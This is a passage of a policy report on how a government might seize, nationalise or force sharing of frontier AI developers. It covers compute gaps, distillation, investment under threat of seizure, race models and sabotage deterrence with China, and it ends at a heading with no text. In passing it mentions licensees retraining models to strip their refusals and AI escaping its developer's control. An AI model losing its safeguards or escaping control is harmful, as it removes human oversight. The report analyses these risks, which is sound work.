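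The monopoly was enforceable mostly because a country or company that knew how a bomb worked still needed uranium and an enormous plant to enrich it. Information was harder to control. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had put together from unclassified sources and interviews. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. For frontier AI, the closest equivalent to enriched uranium is a large cluster of advanced chips. A born-secret rule for training methods would be much harder to enforce, because thousands of people in several countries already work on them.

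### Google's search data

The nearest modern case of forced sharing is the antitrust case against Google's search engine. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in general search. The final judgment of December 2025 requires Google to share its web index and data about users' searches with "qualified competitors" (Sharma, 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*). Fortune (2025) reported that advertising data is exempt and that the remedies last six years.

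Competitors can also show Google's search results and advertisements as their own for five years while they build something better. The law firm Winston & Strawn points out that they are not allowed to train large language models on this material. A similar condition would matter for access to AI models, because a company can copy a model's abilities fairly well by training another model on its answers. Without that condition, access would gradually transfer the model's abilities to competitors.

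A technical committee of independent experts helps enforce the judgment. The court appointed its first three members on 21 January 2026, according to a Justice Department status report (2026). The committee can recommend security standards for the data and help draft standard licences. *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026), by KGI, an institute at Georgetown University, argues that the remedies need technical expertise and close monitoring over time. An order to share AI would need at least as much of both, because a judge cannot easily tell whether a developer has handed over its best training method or an older one.

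Both sides have appealed. Google asked the court to suspend the sharing of data and search results while the appeals are pending, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. In July the government argued that Mehta should not have let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In October the two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as soon as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They also disagree about what the existing judgment requires. Google has told Mehta that the enforcers' demands go beyond what he envisaged, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

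The government filed this case in October 2020, so it has lasted more than six years, and the Bell case took seven. If an AI case took as long, the model named in the original complaint would be obsolete by the time a court ordered the developer to share it with rivals.

### Three ways to make AI companies share

Neither Sanders's bill nor the White House framework would make one frontier developer license its technology to another, and the "analog" models that Upadhyay and colleagues propose would leave out the full systems. To force such a licence, the government would need a new statute or a successful antitrust case. One advantage of an antitrust case is that the government normally pays no compensation for a remedy, whereas it would for a taking. But four American developers are competing fiercely, so it would be hard to show that any of them has a monopoly.

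The first possibility is a compulsory licence. If it covered a model's weights, the developer could hand over the file in a day, and the licensee would need little instruction in how to use it. But the licensee could retrain the model to remove its refusals, so the licence would have to include safety conditions, and somebody would have to inspect every licensee. Each extra copy would give thieves another target.

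A licence on methods would be worth more to a company that wanted to build its own models, but harder for the government to enforce. BASF showed that an owner can describe a process accurately and still leave out the part that matters. An AI developer could likewise hand over 50,000 lines of code without identifying the three settings that took a year to find. The order would have to require the developer to teach licensees, as AT&T did at its symposia, and perhaps to lend them some of its engineers, even though those engineers would be helping their employer's competitors.

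The benefit of forced sharing would depend heavily on how quickly companies could learn the methods. The full benefit of the German patents came at least six years after most of the licences were granted. If AI methods kept halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a company that took six years to master a method would by then need about 500 times as much compute as one using the latest methods. Frontier AI companies would learn much faster, because their staff already know how to train large models, whereas American chemists in 1919 were close to beginners. A rival a few months behind might absorb a new method in weeks, so forced sharing would help the second-best developer most and a newcomer least.

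The second possibility is to let a developer keep each method secret for a fixed time before it has to publish. At the same rate of progress, a competitor using only published methods would need 1.7 times as much compute as the leader with a six-month delay, 2.8 times with a one-year delay and eight times with a two-year delay. A short delay would give the developer little reward for the discovery, but after a long one the published methods would be mostly obsolete. The delay would also give officials time to examine a method and block its publication if it looked dangerous, though any method they let through would be available to every foreign government too.

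Supervised access is the most cautious of the three. Rivals could use a model through the developer's own computers, or study a method in a secure room, while a body like Google's technical committee decided who qualified and monitored them. The developer would keep the weights, and officials could withdraw access from anyone who misused it. This would suit safety researchers and companies that build products on top of a model. It would help a rival developer less, because the rival would depend on a competitor's computers and could not use the answers to train its own model. Bell's rivals in telephone equipment were in much the same position. They had free use of the technology, but Bell still controlled the market.

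### Counting inventions and judging danger

The German and Bell patents were public before the government acted. Any chemist could read BASF's patents in 1913, but could not legally use them without permission. The studies therefore measure the effect of removing a legal barrier to using published knowledge. AI companies are usually free to use a rival's method if they discover it themselves, so the barrier is that they don't know it. Sharing would give them new knowledge, and could therefore have a larger effect than the 17 or 20 per cent in these studies. It would also be harder to undo, because engineers would still know a rival's training method if the government reversed its decision, whereas Congress could have restored the German companies' exclusive rights in 1925.

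The studies also count inventions regardless of what they do, so a new dye and a new explosive each add one to the total. That is reasonable if the aim is economic growth, and the omission is not peculiar to AI, since all four episodes involved technologies that could kill people. But it means that the results do not show whether a government should share. Someone who wants AI to advance faster will see the 20 per cent increase in American chemistry as good and Gross's missing generation of inventions as bad, while someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast to control will see the reverse.

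Secrecy has drawbacks even for readers who want AI capabilities to advance more slowly. It would hold back follow-on work on defences and safety techniques as well as on new capabilities, and outside researchers could not check a developer's claims about a method they were forbidden to see. Supervised access could reduce these problems if safety researchers qualified for it, whereas a born-secret rule would make them worse.

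Physical limits also made sharing chemical patents safer than sharing model weights would be. The Chemical Foundation licensed 727 patents to 326 companies, and each company that wanted to use one needed a plant, raw materials and trained workers. If a company had misused a process, the authorities could have found the plant and closed it. A company licensed to use a model's weights could copy them before the authorities cancelled its licence. Sharing training methods is somewhat closer to the chemical case, because the recipient still has to assemble a large cluster and train a model before anything dangerous exists. The authorities could inspect that cluster, though it would be smaller and harder to find each year as better methods reduced the number of chips required.

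## How many developers would remain and who would invest

A company that receives a rival's training methods still needs a computing cluster, engineers and money to compete. The effect of seizure or nationalisation on the number of frontier developers depends on which of these it supplies and how many developers there are to begin with.

### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

Three American companies are clearly at the frontier. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the independent testing company Artificial Analysis ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon about two points behind Astra. The order changes with the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on a set of commercially valuable tasks, although they found it poor at software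 engineering.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 and Google's best scored 166. This three-point gap is small, since about eight points separate OpenAI's GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, released eight months later. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

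Four is a fair count of American frontier developers, though the fourth could be either xAI or Meta. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has the world's largest AI data centre, but xAI has no model near the top of these rankings. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch's index in April, when the best OpenAI model scored 159.

Chinese developers are close behind American ones. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those benchmarks were general, so the results don't contradict Amodei's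 estimate for hacking. In October the best open-weight model at hacking, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was still six to seven months behind.

Most of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so their lag also measures how soon a given ability becomes available to anyone who can download a model. The main estimates come from Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, and from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

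| What the estimate covers | Date | Lag behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking and computer security | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
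| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon's Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

The shorter lag estimates probably understate how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. When Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. A company can tune a model to well-known tests more easily than to real work.

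### What a newcomer would need

The largest requirement is compute, which researchers usually measure in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest AI sites has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate what chips were inside. The plausible range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

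Horinger is about as large as the world's largest site was in August 2024. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since then. Horinger should have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. The world's largest site passed that level before the spring of 2025, so Horinger would go from two years behind to about three.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capital cost of the site at $6.4 billion. At the same cost per unit of compute, a site as large as Colossus 2 would cost about $90 billion, though Nvidia's more efficient chips may make it cheaper. Comparing single sites also overstates the gap between the United States and China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent.

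A newcomer can rent chips instead of buying them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and several of them rent it out. Competing developers may rent out compute too, as Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of SpaceX's older Colossus 1. But a newcomer needs more compute than a single training run requires, because developers use most of their compute on experiments to find out what works.

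Compute without good methods does not guarantee a good model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, after using an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train it. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later, after using an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵, less than a seventh as many. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index and Grok 4 scored 147, which suggests that xAI gained very little from the extra compute. However, Epoch labels both compute estimates speculative, and the scores' margins of error overlap, so GPT-5 may not have been the better model.

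Hiring people who know the methods is expensive. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as their counterparts at the Chinese developer DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A newcomer would have to match American pay and persuade researchers that it had enough chips for their experiments. It would also lack the data that established developers collect from their customers.

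All of this requires revenue, or investors who expect it. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that two cheap open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If such models stay good enough for most customers, they could eliminate frontier developers' profit margins. A newcomer whose model was four months behind the best would be competing with free weights, so it could charge high prices only if it reached the frontier.

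### How far copying already goes

Companies can copy a good deal without a government order. Sometimes knowing that an idea works is enough. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first model trained to reason at length, several rivals followed within months.

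A more direct method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 97.3 per cent on a mathematics test and 71.5 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions. After training on R1's answers, a version of Alibaba's Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) scored 94.3 and 62.1 per cent. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9 per cent in mathematics but only 33.8 per cent in science. Distillation can therefore transfer narrow skills to a small model, but broad knowledge needs a large one.

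Epoch estimates that distillation lets a follower match a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Epoch acknowledges that this estimate is weak because the available experiments measure different things. Distillation also requires little text. About four billion tokens, or fragments of words, were enough to distil R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. American developers want the US government to regulate distillation, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026).

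These shortcuts probably help explain how Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute. They also reduce what followers would gain from an order to publish weights. An order that applied to models four months after their release would give general-purpose users little they could not already download. It would make more difference in hacking, where open-weight models are further behind.

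Distillation works only while outsiders can use the stronger model. If a government merged the leading developers and kept the best models inside the project, developers that are behind would lose their main shortcut for catching up. A merger could therefore weaken developers outside it, including foreign ones.

### When knowledge is the limit and when compute is

The rate at which AI methods have improved gives a rough way to compare the handicap of outdated methods with that of having less compute. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a developer whose methods are *m* months behind needs 2^(*m*/8) times as much compute as the leader to get the same result. If the leader also has *R* times as much compute, outdated methods are the follower's larger handicap only if 2^(*m*/8) is greater than *R*, or equivalently, if *m* is greater than 8 × log₂*R*.

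A company with half the leader's compute would gain more from the latest methods than from matching the leader's compute if its own methods were more than eight months old. That threshold rises to 27 months for a company with a tenth of the leader's compute and 30 months for one with a fourteenth. The eight-month figure is based on the years up to 2023. If methods now improve twice as fast, the threshold for a company with a tenth of the compute falls to about 13 months, which is still longer than most estimates of the Chinese lag.

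Compute is the main limit on Chinese developers and most makers of open-weight models. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) did together. If those two had learned every American training method overnight, they would still have needed months to train a new model, while the leaders moved further ahead. Some methods, including the transformer, also save more compute at larger scale, so sharing them can help the company with the most chips more than its rivals.

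A rich company that has the chips but still can't build a leading model lacks the knowledge to do so. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are the obvious candidates, along with xAI if Grok 4 fairly reflects its methods.

### The number left after each form of taking

None of the five forms gives a newcomer everything it needs. The table has separate rows for forced sharing of weights and of methods because their effects differ. It starts from four American developers, counting xAI as the fourth, and its numbers are rough.

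| Form of taking | What it supplies to a newcomer | Likely number of American frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| A share in the companies | Nothing | 4, or 3 if the weakest can no longer raise money |
| One whole company | Nothing directly, but staff and former owners may leave with skills and cash | 3 to 5 |
| Direction without ownership | Nothing, apart from early use of a model for some customers | 4 |
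| Merger into one project | Nothing, and the project may take the available chips | 1 |
| Forced sharing of weights | A working model that is soon out of date | 4 |
| Forced sharing of methods | Knowledge, for companies that already have compute | 5 to 7 |

The upper figure for shared methods assumes that Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all reach the frontier. All three have the money and the data centres, and Meta and Microsoft have each built a site that was once the largest in the world. Forced sharing could therefore nearly double the number of frontier developers even if no small company joined them.

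A government that wanted small companies to compete would have to give them access to compute, for instance by reserving part of every large data centre for newcomers at a regulated price. None of the main proposals does this at close to the scale that frontier training requires. The newcomers would also need several years of guaranteed access, because a company that trained one good model and then lost its chips would soon fall behind.

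Forced sharing might also reduce the number of developers over time. A developer spends billions on experiments because a better model lets it charge high prices for a few months. If it had to hand the resulting methods to a competitor such as Amazon immediately, it would earn less in those months, and its investors might prefer to wait for another company to pay for the next discovery.

### Investment under threat of seizure

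The possibility of a taking can change investment long before any taking happens. Suppose a project costs *K* and would be worth *V* to its investors. They think the government will seize it with probability *q* and, if it does, will pay them a fraction *c* of its value. They should invest if

[(1 − *q*) + *qc*] × *V* ≥ *K*

The first term in the brackets is the chance of keeping the project, and the second is the chance of losing it multiplied by the share of its value that the government pays back. Investors can therefore tolerate any probability of seizure up to (1 − *K*/*V*) ÷ (1 − *c*).

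If a cluster and training run cost $100 billion and would be worth $150 billion, a 20 per cent chance of seizure without compensation reduces the expected value to $120 billion, which still exceeds the cost. The expected value falls below the cost once the chance of seizure exceeds one third. If the government would pay half the value, that threshold rises to two thirds. If it would pay at least two thirds of the value, investors would recover their costs even if seizure were certain.

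| Value of a project that costs $100 billion | Highest tolerable probability of seizure, no compensation | Highest tolerable probability, half compensation |
|---|---|---|
| $110 billion | 9% | 18% |
| $150 billion | 33% | 67% |
| $300 billion | 67% | Any |

The threat of seizure or nationalisation stops the least profitable projects first, and these often belong to weaker developers. If investors expected every company to face the same risk, the leader might keep building while the third- and fourth-placed companies gave up, so the threat alone could concentrate the industry. A government might instead target only the leader, which would discourage the leader but not its rivals.

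The probability covers the whole life of the project, so modest annual risks add up. A 10 per cent chance each year comes to 34 per cent over four years, which is just enough to stop the $150 billion project if investors receive nothing until the end. Projects that repay their costs within a year or two are much safer. This favours chips that a company can rent out immediately over research that may take several years to produce a model.

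Ordinary American law requires compensation at fair market value, so *c* is close to one, and Schneier's plan to buy failed companies should deter few investors. Under Ackerman's confiscation, *c* is zero. The matching rule in Sanders's bill resembles a seizure that is certain to happen and pays half compensation, so it would stop the $150 billion project.

Even full compensation may not restore investors' confidence. Courts can take years to award it, and compensation at market value leaves out any profit that the owners expected but other buyers did not. Requiring developers to disclose their methods in return for a licence might also reduce a company's value without any compensation.

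Investors don't seem very frightened so far. Calls for nationalisation multiplied during 2026, and Anthropic still raised about $81 billion in November. We can't tell from the sale whether buyers thought seizure was unlikely, expected the government to pay a good price, or expected profits large enough to justify the risk. The sale suggests that talk of nationalisation alone has little effect on investment. A bill close to passing or a first seizure would probably be a much better test of how investors would react.

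The calculation applies only to money investors have not yet spent. Once a company has built a cluster, it will keep using it as long as sales cover the running costs, however likely seizure becomes. Existing data centres would stay in use while companies stopped ordering new ones, so for a year or two politicians might conclude that the threat had done no harm.

### Moving, hiding and starting again

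A developer that fears seizure could move abroad. It could copy its weights in minutes, but most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and a data centre can't move. The June export controls on Anthropic's models showed how quickly the US government can treat a model as a controlled product. More plausibly, the developer would build its next cluster abroad and not replace its American ones as they age. It would depend on its host government, which could seize the cluster too, and on American permission to import the chips.

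A cheaper option is to hide results. If officials were likely to seize any model above a certain level of ability, a developer could keep its best model for its own researchers and sell a weaker one. That would lower *q* but also *V*, because customers pay most for the best model. A company with large cash reserves could afford this for longer than one that needs sales to pay for its chips. Officials and outside safety researchers would know less about the most capable systems. Required tests during training would make hiding results harder, though a clever training method is easier to hide than a finished model.

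A developer could also publish its weights or methods before the government seized them. Publication would destroy most of their commercial value, so it makes no sense for an owner who expects fair compensation, but an owner who expects to lose everything has much less reason to hold back. A founder who objects to military use might prefer public release on principle. A threat of confiscation without payment could therefore lead a developer to release the model that the government wanted to control. Officials could try to forbid publication first, but a single employee might still leak the model.

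Companies in other industries often pay out profits to protect against expropriation, because a government can't seize cash that shareholders have already received. OpenAI and Anthropic have few profits to pay out. Google's parent could pay out money it now spends on Google DeepMind, and any developer could rent chips instead of buying them or pay its staff in cash rather than shares. Each of these steps would leave the company with less money for new research and a smaller reserve.

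If a government seizes a developer's intellectual property, the developer's employees may leave, as a group of OpenAI employees did in 2021 to start Anthropic, whose model now ranks above OpenAI's. Starting a rival would cost far more today. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, and that Grok 4 took more than 20 times as many two years later. The top three companies in Artificial Analysis's ranking all existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

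If the government pays more for a company, it discourages investors elsewhere less but gives the founders more money to start again. At Anthropic's recent market value, a full buyout would pay the shareholders about $1.7 trillion. A small part of that would buy a very large cluster, and California law would let the researchers join the new company at once. Nationalising one company could therefore leave five developers instead of four. That would be very unlikely if the government had also reserved all the advanced chips for its own project.

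### Whether public money could replace private capital

A defender of nationalisation can accept this calculation and reply that private investment would no longer matter. The state can borrow more cheaply than any company, doesn't need to make a profit, and doesn't face the risk of seizure that private investors do. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme suggest that the state can pay for very large technical projects when it chooses to.

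*Claude Opus 4.6 pushes the envelope*, a newsletter issue, reports that four cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. That is more than three times the federal research and development budget and nearly a tenth of total federal spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out. Epoch calculates that the data-centre build-out is already larger than the Manhattan Project and Apollo were at their peaks.

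A public project would not need all that money, because much of the compute serves paying customers. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training run could need five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of H100-equivalents by 2030, which would require a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. The United States could afford that over several years if Congress kept approving the money.

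Timing could be harder to get right than total investment. Huawei's buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of work on the shell to full operation. If the size of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, a government that ordered a copy of today's largest site and took two years to build it would open a site less than a tenth the size of the largest one at that time. A private company can change its order when it sees a rival build something larger, whereas a public project may have to wait for the next budget.

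Extra money also doesn't help if manufacturers can't make enough chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, partly because China is short of the fast memory AI chips need. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The Chinese government would still face this limit if it doubled its spending on AI, but the American government would not as long as its project could buy from Nvidia.

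Public money would therefore go furthest if the seizure left only one developer. If the government merged the American companies and stopped other frontier training at home, its project would only have to stay ahead of foreign rivals, and China has roughly a seventh as much compute as the United States. The project could spend far less than private companies do now and still lead, though AI would probably advance more slowly. If the government took over one company and left three private ones, Congress would have to increase that company's funding about as fast as investors increased funding for the other three.

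## Racing between companies and between states

The main safety argument for a merger is that a single American project that only had to stay ahead of China could test its models for longer than four companies competing for the same customers. The strength of this argument depends on how much harm is done by the present race, meaning competition in which developers cut safety work or caution to be first. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A merger would end the race among American companies, but it could intensify the one with China.

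### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later work on AI races often builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between zero and one. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works, whatever safety levels the losing teams chose.

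A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team cuts safety until a better chance of winning is no longer worth the extra danger. Where that point lies depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, all *n* teams choose *s* = *µ*/(*en*).
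- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

In each case *s* cannot exceed 1. A leader with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1 would take a 60 per cent risk of disaster, because if it were any more careful, the second team would gain by undercutting it. The table applies the formulas with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

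| Number of teams | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% | 75% |

In this table, a disaster is generally more likely when there are more teams or when teams know more. However, adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 2.1 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

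### What each form of taking would do

Merging all four American developers would eliminate the risk in this model, because a team without rivals has no reason to cut safety. If the state took over one company and ran it separately, there would still be four teams and the risk would stay at 61 per cent.

Forced sharing of methods could raise the number of developers to seven and the risk to 75 per cent. It would also narrow the leader's lead. The leader's safety is its lead divided by its enmity (Δ/*e*), so if the lead fell from 0.4 to 0.2, a leader with an enmity of 1 would halve its safety, and the risk would rise from 60 to 80 per cent. Sharing would also reveal capabilities, which usually increases the risk. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing discoveries among the ways to build trust and so reduce enmity, but enmity would have to halve to offset a halving of the lead.

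A state share in every company would affect the risk only by reducing enmity between them. If the state owned half of each company and a separate founder owned the other half, managers who served their shareholders would value a dollar of a rival's profit at 50 cents. That is an enmity of 0.5 in the model, and it would reduce the risk with four teams from 61 to 39 per cent. If the state had 5 per cent and each founder 19 per cent, the risk would fall only to 59 per cent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise to share exceptional profits, which should reduce enmity in a similar way. But sharing profits would not remove other reasons to mind a rival's success, such as a founder's belief that the rival is reckless.

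### Where the model could mislead

The model assumes that any team can make its AI perfectly safe if it goes slowly enough. If nobody knows how to do that, even a project with no rivals could cause a disaster. The model also assumes that safety always costs speed. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a forum discussion of the paper, pointed out that developers may need some safety for their systems to work well in the real world.

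Another assumption is that each team chooses its safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously. When the firms are level and their models are only slightly more capable than safety research can handle, both can pause, since each knows that the other would respond if it broke away. When capabilities are further ahead of safety research, they race. Faster progress on safety and a greater danger both make pausing more likely. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain. Knowledge of a rival therefore increases the danger when firms choose only once, but can reduce it when they can observe and respond to each other. Real developers release models every few months, which is closer to the continuous case.

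Gan's own model also leads to a different conclusion about forced sharing. Each lab decides how much of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. Finishing early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys them all. If every lab published every finding at once, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to rush. This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' result because the sharing is continuous. After a single transfer of methods, the followers would be closer behind and every lab could still race. The realistic proposals require much less than continuous publication. A developer allowed to keep each method secret for six months would still have a reason to race for a six-month lead, and the methods it published would be available to China as well.

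The models' results are more consistent on the effect of the number of developers. In Gan's calculation, the risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the differences between these figures are informative. Gan also keeps each lab's compute fixed however many labs there are, whereas merging labs would pool their compute. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, avoid this problem by holding the industry's total resources fixed, and they too find that splitting those resources among more firms raises both speed and risk. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

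### Rivalry that improves safety

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect that merging Western AGI projects into one would reduce racing between those companies, but perhaps not by much. Competition also gives companies reasons to be careful. They look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

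Competition does least to reduce the most serious risks, because customers can't easily judge the chance that a future model will escape its developer's control, though they can often tell whether a chatbot is rude or a coding agent deletes files. A developer's reputation for safety also doesn't guarantee that it will support strict rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act.

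Rivalry could also continue inside a merged project, as it did between the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. Forethought counts this against a merger, but rivalry within a project is probably less serious than rivalry between companies. Two teams in one project may compete for chips and promotion, but their director can inspect both models and refuse to use either, a power no one has over OpenAI and Anthropic. This advantage disappears if the director rewards whichever team finishes first.

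### The race with China

Forethought argues that the longer the American lead over China, the less the United States needs to race. A merged project would pool the companies' compute, so it might build an early lead that it could use later to proceed more cautiously.

The gain could be large. If four equal companies pooled their compute, the project would have four times as much as each had before. Better methods have been reducing the compute needed for a given result at a rate that would take about 16 months to provide the same gain, while the average Chinese lag is seven months. But returns diminish, and in Gan's model quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. The companies would also still need many of the chips to serve their customers.

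China could respond by merging its own developers, and might do so faster than the United States because its government already influences who gets compute. If both countries quadrupled the compute of their best project, the ratio between them would not change, and both would move faster. Forethought also expects bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas to slow an American project, and notes that China might try to slow it further, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Its best guess is that an American merger would intensify the race with China.

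Forethought calls this a rough note and says the guess would be wrong if China lacked the chips to keep up. That now looks like a serious possibility. China can pool its chips only once, and it has far fewer than the United States. A closed American project would also stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. The American lead would therefore probably grow for at least a year or two. China's leaders might still race harder, because they would see four commercial companies replaced by a government project with a military purpose.

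In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between states more stable. She thinks the main danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other. This is a reason to shorten that period, but the argument doesn't cover the risk that developers can't control their AI, only the risk of wars that start by mistake. A secret national project would make it harder for other governments to know how far the United States had got.

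### Whether a national project invites sabotage

China could also try to stop an American project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue against a new Manhattan Project for this reason in *Superintelligence Strategy*. If a state openly tries to build superintelligence first, they expect its rivals to sabotage the project rather than accept either permanent inferiority or the risk that the AI escapes control and harms everyone. The rivals would begin with cyberattacks and, if necessary, go as far as strikes on data centres. The three call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, and they think it already exists. Hendrycks told Lawfare that racing ahead was also unreliable because neither side could count on a substantial lead.

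Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps and estimates how likely each is, assuming the earlier ones hold:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

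Multiplying these together gives about 25 per cent. The second may be the weakest, since China would fear retaliation and might think it could catch up anyway. It would also have no obvious moment to act, because private companies add chips and train larger models gradually.

A merger would provide that moment, because an announcement that the government was moving the country's leading researchers and chips into one project would be much easier to treat as a threat than news of another data centre. The project might also be easier to strike, since it might put its largest cluster in one place, whereas the four companies' sites are spread across many.

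*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) replies that private ownership doesn't keep spies or saboteurs away. It says Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab already. Large private data centres are also visible from space, as Chinese ones are. If attacks will come anyway, a government project may be better able to withstand them.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if frontier projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles. China could use hacking or sabotage to damage a poorly protected company, but faced with a well-protected national project, it would have to either do nothing or start a war.

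The sabotage argument therefore counts more against announcing a bid for dominance than against public ownership. A government could own a project and still offer China inspections, as Belfield proposes for the last phase of his partnership. Private companies that publicly promised to give America permanent superiority would provoke much the same fear. But a government could hardly hide the purpose of a project that Congress had funded to beat China.

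### Whether a project built to win could stop

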